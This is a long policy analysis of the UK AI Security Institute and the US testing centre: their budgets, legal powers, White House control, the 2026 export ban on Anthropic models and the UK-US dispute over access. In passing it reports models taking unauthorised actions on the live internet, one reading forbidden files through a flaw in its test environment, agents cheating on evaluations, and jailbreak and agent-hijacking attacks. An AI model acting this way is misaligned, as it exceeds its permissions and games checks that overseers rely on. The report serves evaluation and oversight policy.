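The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the NCSC. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies had similar accidents that summer, so the institute's accident doesn't show that governments are worse testers than developers. But giving a dangerous model to outside evaluators adds another place where something can go wrong, whether they work for a national institute or an international laboratory.

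### Whether the institute should have legal powers

No law requires companies to share their models, so the institute can lose access suddenly. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that restoring access took 17 days.

The government once seemed ready to change this. In its reply to a committee of MPs, it promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even then, the stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems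 at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. That approach suits a tool for sorting job applications better than a model whose weights anyone can copy on release.

Pressure on the government grew in 2026. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Two months later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a longer argument in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

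The committee admired the institute's work but listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their use. It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. It also wanted the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

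These are strong arguments. Companies currently have the final say on both access and release, although other people bear much of the risk. An institute that needs a company's goodwill for future tests has a reason to soften its findings from earlier ones. There is no evidence that the UK institute has done this, and its report on Astra was unflattering, but a legal right to test would remove that incentive.

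The main difficulty with such a right is that most of the companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the committee itself acknowledged. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it elsewhere first, and people abroad could still use it to attack Britain. A legal right might not have solved the problem in September either, because American companies would have had to disobey either the British or the American government, and they have more to lose by disobeying their own.

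Compulsion could also reduce the access and help the institute now gets. A company forced to provide a model can hand over the ordinary commercial version at the last permitted moment. Unfiltered models and frank conversations with engineers are easier to get from a willing partner. The law could demand unfiltered versions, but it would be hard to require engineers to be helpful. The committee recognised some of this risk, since it wanted to protect voluntary cooperation as well as add powers.

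One compromise is to keep the institute as a scientific tester and give the powers to a separate regulator, much as the human rights committee suggested. Companies might remain open with an institute that could not punish them, but they would soon become as guarded with it as with the regulator if the regulator acted on its findings. The most promising version seems to be a narrow duty to provide models before release, enforced by another body, because it would secure access without making the institute decide which models may be sold.

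The government has moved a little in this direction. In October 2026 it said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, and look at ways to report serious incidents and near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause as going much further, giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

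Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, with Inspect as the common software. The institute would help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. It would also do more research on ways to verify developers' claims about their systems and trace the actions of AI agents. Its independence from both AI superpowers would make it a credible broker on these subjects.

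The best argument for this plan is that neither Washington nor a company could take the work away. The government estimates that the testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. But private testers also need companies' permission to see unreleased models, and they are less likely than a government office to learn what the security services know about attackers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the new role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The plan would work better alongside pre-deployment testing than in place of it.

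At the end of November, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about AI safety (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs on 30 November and set out four principles, which Byrne (2026) published with the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One principle is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. The principle leaves open whether a company could refuse to let them in.

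## How the US institute works and who directs it

Like its British counterpart, the US institute cannot compel a company to share a model. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and mostly voluntary technical standards. In 2026 the White House, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's export-control officials made the most important decisions about access to American frontier models, while the institute kept part of the testing.

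### A small office in a standards agency

NIST has some advantages as the home of a testing office. It has no regulatory power, so a company can show its staff an unfinished model without fearing a fine, and engineers already know the agency from decades of work on computer security. But the institute shares a budget with laboratories that study subjects ranging from quantum physics to building fires, and it answers to a commerce secretary whose job is to promote American business.

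Published figures for the US institute's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives $15 million and calls that too little for the work the US institute has to do. All three figures are less than 1% of the $1.85 billion Congress gave NIST for the 2026 financial year.

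For 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the institute's share to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The institute would still have only about a third of its British counterpart's budget. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

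No act of Congress establishes the institute, so a commerce secretary can rename it or rewrite its tasks by announcement. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would establish the institute in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

The institute has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

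### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

After the announcement at Bletchley Park, the institute spent its first months hiring staff and negotiating with companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first to sign agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. The voluntary agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute survived, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's statement, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. FedScoop observed that the institute's main role looked much the same. CIO Dive quoted a technology trade association that welcomed the continued emphasis on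 voluntary testing, but also reported concern about staff departures and proposed cuts at NIST.

The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the order makes "super intelligence" the official term for AI in general.

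The institute's tasks have changed more than FedScoop's early assessment suggests. The table compares the tasks the Biden administration announced in November 2023 with those listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

| Subject | Founding tasks | Present tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
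| Risks | Dangerous capabilities, and harms such as discrimination by algorithms | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Rules | Write technical guidance that regulators could use | Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for showing where content came from | None listed |
| Foreign models | None listed | Compare them with American models; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
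| Work abroad | Cooperate with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology; ensure US dominance of international standards |

Both versions include testing for the most dangerous capabilities, but the current one omits discrimination and help for regulators and adds competition with China. A March 2026 presentation lists five focus areas for the institute, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy and including support for the adoption of American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). These goals give the institute a reason to want the American models it evaluates to do well.

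### What the institute tests and publishes

The institute's best-known results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to keep a model from refusing it. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

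The gap is large, but it comes from testing one known technique, and developers can train models to resist known techniques. The institute's interest in promoting American AI is another reason for caution. Still, the UK institute got past a later DeepSeek model's refusals in 2026 just by trying again a few times, so the American finding probably reflects a real weakness.

The institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2. It has published much less about American models recently. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in the institute, and according to other reports, officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let the institute keep publishing where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on its findings,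 and he praised its work on DeepSeek.

The institute still makes some of its research public. NIST's website carries news of the institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. ABC News therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the institute had stopped making its research public. The restriction on publishing seems to affect American models most. If so, foreign governments can read the institute's findings on the Chinese models their citizens use, but not on the American ones.

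The institute also works on measurement methods. Early in 2026 it released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests, and asked for public comment. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) links the draft to Lutnick's instruction to write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards. The institute's research blog has discussed AI agents that cheat on evaluations. For example, an agent that finds a published solution to a hacking exercise gets a high score without showing that it can hack.

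The institute does some of this work with outside companies. In October, Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem, the first product of its partnership with the institute. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships help a small office do more, but Scale also sells its services to the companies whose models the benchmark will test.

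### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The US government, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, now had to consider what would happen if criminals or hostile states got such a model. According to The Next Web, the White House argued over its response for weeks, and in May it scrapped a draft order that would have required 90 days of testing. On 2 June Trump signed a much less demanding order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026).

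The order creates a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
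4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

Under the order, a company that wants to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 May could let the government start testing it on 1 April. The 30 days come before this release to partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The public might therefore get the model much later than 30 days after testing starts.

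The order does not mention the US institute. It requires the agencies designing the process to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but does not include NIST among those the NSA must consult about particular models. This fits the institute's description of its own role, which is limited to leading unclassified evaluations. The split makes sense because the NSA knows far more about how states break into computers, and publishing its tests would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the most important tests.

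### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is separate from NIST, administers export controls. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

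Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament that the Netherlands had not known about the decision beforehand and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, called the ban "chaotic".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Fable 5, which Anthropic had described as the safer version, stayed offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

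OpenAI had intended to release GPT-5.6 widely, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with about 20 approved customers. The company said it did not think this sort of process should become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Later in July, journalists learned that the administration was also deciding who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models in cybersecurity. The companies had previously chosen their own partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements can be true, since choosing a model's first customers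 is different from approving its release, but the difference may matter little to a company waiting to sell its model.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), his October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, pointed out that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

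Conner sets out the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks the government was in effect licensing models, because it now set the standard, picked the early users and decided when everyone else could have the model. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, its next request, to OpenAI, carried an implied threat. OpenAI agreed "voluntarily" two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

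The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer covers only what the section authorises, so it does not stop the government from using powers it already has, such as export controls, which come from an existing statute. The Commerce Department could therefore block Anthropic's models without contradicting the order's wording, although doing so plainly undercut the promise that cooperation would be voluntary.

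Writers at Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This gives companies only limited protection, because a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge, and suing the government could delay its model by more than 30 days.

The order's critics include Trump's opponents and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described it as involuntary preapproval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* criticized company-by-company decisions without clear rules.

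"Licensing" seems a fair description of the system in June and July, when two leading companies could not release their models as they wished until officials agreed. How it has worked since August is less clear, as the administration reportedly finished the framework that month and kept it secret. An ordinary licensing system would at least publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. Conner worries that without such rules a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give his own party early access to a model before an election. He has no evidence that either has happened.

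Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous release. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and review by the courts. This is better than returning to voluntary testing because the government could act quickly but would still have to explain itself afterwards.

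### The White House and the institute

The White House has also gained influence over the institute itself. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

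The institute is still formally part of the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November, citing two former government officials, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Budd addressed his June letter about the institute's publications to Kratsios and Cairncross and sent Lutnick a copy.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new four-member Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's AI work, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). In September the administration had asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but by November it had not said how it would monitor them.

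Some people quoted by ABC News thought closer ties to the president could bring the institute more attention and money, while critics feared officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because the institute's results will matter more if the people deciding on releases read them, but those people will also have more opportunity to interfere. Publishing the evaluations, even after a delay, would make interference easier to detect.

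### Differences from the UK institute

| Point of comparison | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million to $15 million | £66 million |
| Mission | Test for security risks and promote American AI | Study and reduce serious security risks |
| Position in government | In NIST; informal reporting to the White House | Directorate of a government department |
| Leadership | Acting head since July 2026 | Directors in post |
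| Legal basis | No statute of its own; a House committee has advanced a bill | No statute of its own; ministers once promised one |
| Power to obtain models | None | None |
| Government's power over the main developers | Strong, because most are American | Weak, because most are foreign |
| Recent publications | Mostly about Chinese models | About both American and Chinese models |

The two institutes have equally little legal backing, but the US government has more legal power over AI companies than the UK government does. American companies know that the Commerce Department can shut off a model within days, so they have a reason to cooperate with any federal tester. The UK institute relies only on goodwill, which was not enough in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

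The US institute's purpose also ties it more closely to the companies. Its mission statement describes it as their main contact in government, and it tests models from their foreign competitors. The UK institute has fewer domestic companies to protect, so its criticism of an American model is easier to believe, but it still depends on American companies for access to their models.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, after elections brought new governments to power. The new US administration also gave its institute commercial goals, and in 2026 it changed the institute's managers and restricted what the institute could publish. Obernolte's bill would make the institute harder to abolish, but protecting its findings would require a further provision, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish.

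## How far the UK and US institutes work together

The UK institute has a larger budget and the US government has power over the main developers, so each side has a reason to work with the other. Their cooperation could range from using the same software to accepting each other's conclusions without checking them.

### Five levels of cooperation

Suppose two institutes want to know whether a new model can break into a power company's network. They could cooperate at five levels, from weakest to strongest.

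1. **Sharing methods.** They use the same tasks, software or scoring rules, but each tests whatever models it can get. This gives away few secrets. Anyone can download Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software.
2. **Exchanging staff.** An evaluator who spends six months at the other institute learns things that written guidance leaves out, such as how long to keep trying when a model fails. The host has to let the visitor see unfinished work.
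3. **Sharing findings.** Each tells the other what it has found, including results it will not publish. This is harder because a finding may reveal a company's secrets or a method of attack, and the institute's agreement with the company may forbid it.
4. **Testing the same model together.** Both get access at about the same time, agree who will do what and compare results before reporting them.
5. **Relying on each other's results.** One institute skips a test because the other has already done it. American and British medicines regulators do this with inspections of drug factories. It saves the most work, but an institute that relies on another also inherits its mistakes.

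Institutes don't have to go through these levels in order. For example, two institutes can test a model together without exchanging staff. But higher levels usually require consent from more people. Two institutes can share methods whenever they like, but to test an unreleased model together they need the developer's consent. In 2026 Britain found that they might also need the consent of the developer's government.

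### The 2024 memorandum

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The two governments said their institutes would develop a common approach to evaluations and share information about models' capabilities and risks. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model and said they would explore staff exchanges.

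These plans covered the first four levels, though the governments planned only to "explore" exchanging staff, and information sharing was subject to national laws and contracts. The governments did not promise to rely on each other's results.

The memorandum of understanding records what the two governments intend to do. It is not legally binding, so either could stop cooperating without breaking a treaty or paying a penalty. The AI companies did not sign it, and it gave neither institute a right to see their models. Donelan and Raimondo had both left office within ten months of signing it. In September 2025 the two countries' new governments again said that the institutes would exchange staff, as part of a wider technology agreement. That agreement was not binding either, and the US government put it on hold in December.

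### The joint tests of late 2024

The US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic soon allowed the UK and US institutes to go further than the memorandum required. In autumn 2024 they jointly tested two models before release. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

The two teams ran separate but complementary tests. They tested both models' cyber skills, knowledge of biology, and ability to write software and develop AI. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British team found it could get past them routinely.

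The results on cyber skills agreed less well. The American team used 40 public hacking challenges, while the British team used 47, some public and some its own, and reported results for those at "apprentice" level.

| Model | US test: solved | US test: best other model | UK test: solved | UK test: best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

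Sonnet did slightly worse than the best other model on the American test but better on the British one. Its shortfall on the American test was a single challenge out of 40, so that difference means little. The results for o1 differed by more. It did clearly better than the best other model on the American test but was well behind a rival on the British one, so a government that had read only the American figures would have thought it the best model yet at hacking.

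The two teams' results could differ without either making a mistake, because success rates depend on the test as well as the model. The disagreement is a good argument for testing together, since the teams could see it and look for the reason. It also suggests that they shouldn't rely on each other's results until their methods are much closer.

### Joint work since then

In January 2025 the US institute described another exercise with British testers. They studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time against an agent built on the upgraded Sonnet. The two teams developed new attacks that raised this to 81%. The model was already public, so this was the kind of test the memorandum had described.

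Both institutes kept testing unreleased systems in 2025, but much of this work looks more like a division of labour than joint testing. That September, OpenAI said the US institute had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, while the UK institute had tested the agent's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in versions unavailable to the public. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the testers also saw data from the company's filters, and that Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found. A company can host two government teams in this way without either seeing the other's results.

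Their assessments of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 needed no American company's permission.

Reported restrictions in June 2026 on what the US institute publishes have made another joint report like those of 2024 less likely. The two institutes could still test an American model together privately, and outsiders might never learn of it.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved users could use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

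Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Kelly also relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave no reason. The Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. But people who spoke to the Financial Times said there was private concern in the institute and elsewhere in government.

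On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

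On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; the UK institute has not tested Mythos 5.1 |
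| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute has tested |
| 9 September | British news sites relay the Financial Times' report about Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Trump meets Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the UN |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms it |
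| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal |
| 1 December | The UK institute publishes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

### How long the interruption lasted

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that restoring access took 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, and the interruption probably lasted longer.

The institute had missed its chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release by 1 September, so Anthropic had stopped sharing models by then, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra at the start of September, so OpenAI stopped later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the White House request with the models that both companies released on 22 September, which suggests that OpenAI stopped sharing during the three weeks after Astra's release.

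It is just as hard to date when access resumed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the date of the Telegraph's report but not when the administration changed its mind or when a company next shared a model. The best evidence that access did resume is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which OpenAI must have arranged specially. The institute therefore had privileged access to a new OpenAI model again by 1 December, though perhaps not before the model's release.

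It is also uncertain whether the White House caused the first refusal. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but the model was released on 1 September, so the order could hardly have affected it unless it came that day. Anthropic had another possible motive. Ticong reports that 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the UK institute's July incident involved Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident.

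An early request from Washington still seems the likelier cause. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only a set of US organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to reach "domestic and international partners", so the government evidently had some say by then. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, but the UK institute was still able to test that model.

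### What the institute missed

The UK institute could have used Fable 5.1 as soon as it went on sale to the public in Britain. But the filters would have hidden much of what the model could do, and those capabilities matter if someone steals the model or gets past the filters.

The timing mattered too, because a company can strengthen its safeguards fairly easily before release, while findings that arrive a month later may mean changing a product that customers already use. The UK institute also had an unusually good reason to examine this model. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had watched Mythos 5 misbehave on the live internet, so it was well placed to check whether the new model was really better.

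Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes testing by other outsiders: METR, an independent evaluator, and several contractors. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. These tests reduce the loss, but Anthropic chose the testers.

The UK institute might not have been able to run every test anyway, because it had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. The pause would not have stopped it from testing Mythos 5.1 in biology or in simulated computer systems, which is how it tested Astra.

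### The American security argument

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason to delay sharing. In an Anthropic test with some of the Firefox browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. A government that learns of such a model will want to repair its own networks before more people can use the model.

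The UK institute's July incident had also recently shown that an extra tester adds risk, and American officials could find it worrying without doubting British good faith. The risk isn't unique to Britain, though. Anthropic's system card mentions an outside testing partner that saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping models from British testers does not address the bigger danger of theft from the companies.

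Letting the home country go first also has a precedent. At the 2023 summit, the governments that agreed on testing adopted a text, drafted by Britain, that left each country in charge of the models developed on its territory. A British government might well ask for the same thing if the leading companies were in London.

But these arguments support giving American testers a head start, which need not stop British testers from examining a model before release. If a company gave the US government a model 30 days before release and the most urgent checks took ten days, British testers could still have 20. In September the companies released models to customers before the UK institute had tested them. Once the filtered version of Anthropic's model was on sale, withholding the unfiltered version from an allied government's evaluators could have added little security, and it delayed findings that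 might have helped American defenders.

The official's remark about "American companies" concerns who should decide, not whether sharing is safe. If the White House takes it literally, better security at the UK institute would not guarantee future access.

### Why one government could change the terms

The UK institute can get access to a model only if the developer agrees to share it and the US government does not object. Before September, the second condition was easy to overlook because the US government had not publicly objected to the institute's access.

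This time the White House seems to have asked the companies rather than formally ordered them, and at least Anthropic appears to have complied. After the export ban in June and the government approval of partner lists that Constantin reported in July, refusing a request about British testers would have been risky, because the companies could not be sure it was optional.

The non-binding 2024 memorandum gave Britain no protection because it dealt with cooperation between the two institutes, and the request came from a White House office that neither controls. The US institute was badly placed to object even if it wanted to, because the head of that office, Sean Cairncross, had been helping to manage the institute since the spring.

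A minister's lobbying got Britain its access back within weeks, which is some evidence that the relationship is strong. Britain is a close ally with a respected institute, and a smaller country might have waited much longer. But the US administration only withdrew a request, and as far as anyone outside government knows, it did not promise Britain that it wouldn't make another.

This puts British ministers in an awkward position. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow louder. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump has argued that they largely should be. If Britain regulates American companies more firmly, Washington may have more reason to reconsider what it lets them share.

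### The partnership with Canada

On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes that dates from May 2024. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The two countries will develop compatible standards for AI security, so that each can recognise practices that meet the other's.
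- **Information.** They will share more of it, using the channels of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work.** The institutes will regularly exchange what they know about frontier capabilities, new risks and methods of evaluation. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

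The promise about sensitive information is the most useful, because an institute that finds a way to make a model help with a weapon cannot send the details by ordinary email, and the intelligence services already have secure ways to share them. The promises about staff and testing are weaker. More than two years after their first agreement, the two governments are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although their institutes do join wider exercises with the other members of the international network.

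| Level | UK and US | UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Yes, including joint work on agent hijacking | Yes, with regular exchanges promised |
| Exchanging staff | Planned in 2024 and again in 2025 | To be explored |
| Sharing findings | Promised in 2024, within the limits of laws and contracts | Promised, with secure channels for sensitive reports |
| Testing the same model together | Two unreleased models in 2024; little public sign of such tests since | Coordinated evaluations to be explored |
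| Relying on each other's results | No sign of it | No; the work on standards concerns security practices, not test results |

The UK–US relationship has reached the fourth level, but only when American companies and officials allowed it. The UK–Canada relationship is at the third, at least on paper. Neither government controls the other's access to the leading American models, so this relationship is less exposed to a sudden reversal, but neither can offer the other that access. If the UK institute finds a dangerous weakness in an unreleased American model, its agreement with the developer may determine whether it can warn its Canadian colleagues, and the US government may also want a say.

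## What the network of national institutes does

Britain, Canada and the United States also work with seven other members in the international network. As far as its published reports show, the network tests only models that are already public, so it doesn't need companies' permission for most of its work. Testing only public models makes it easier for the ten governments to cooperate, but leaves out the unreleased models that governments know least about.

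### Members, money and structure

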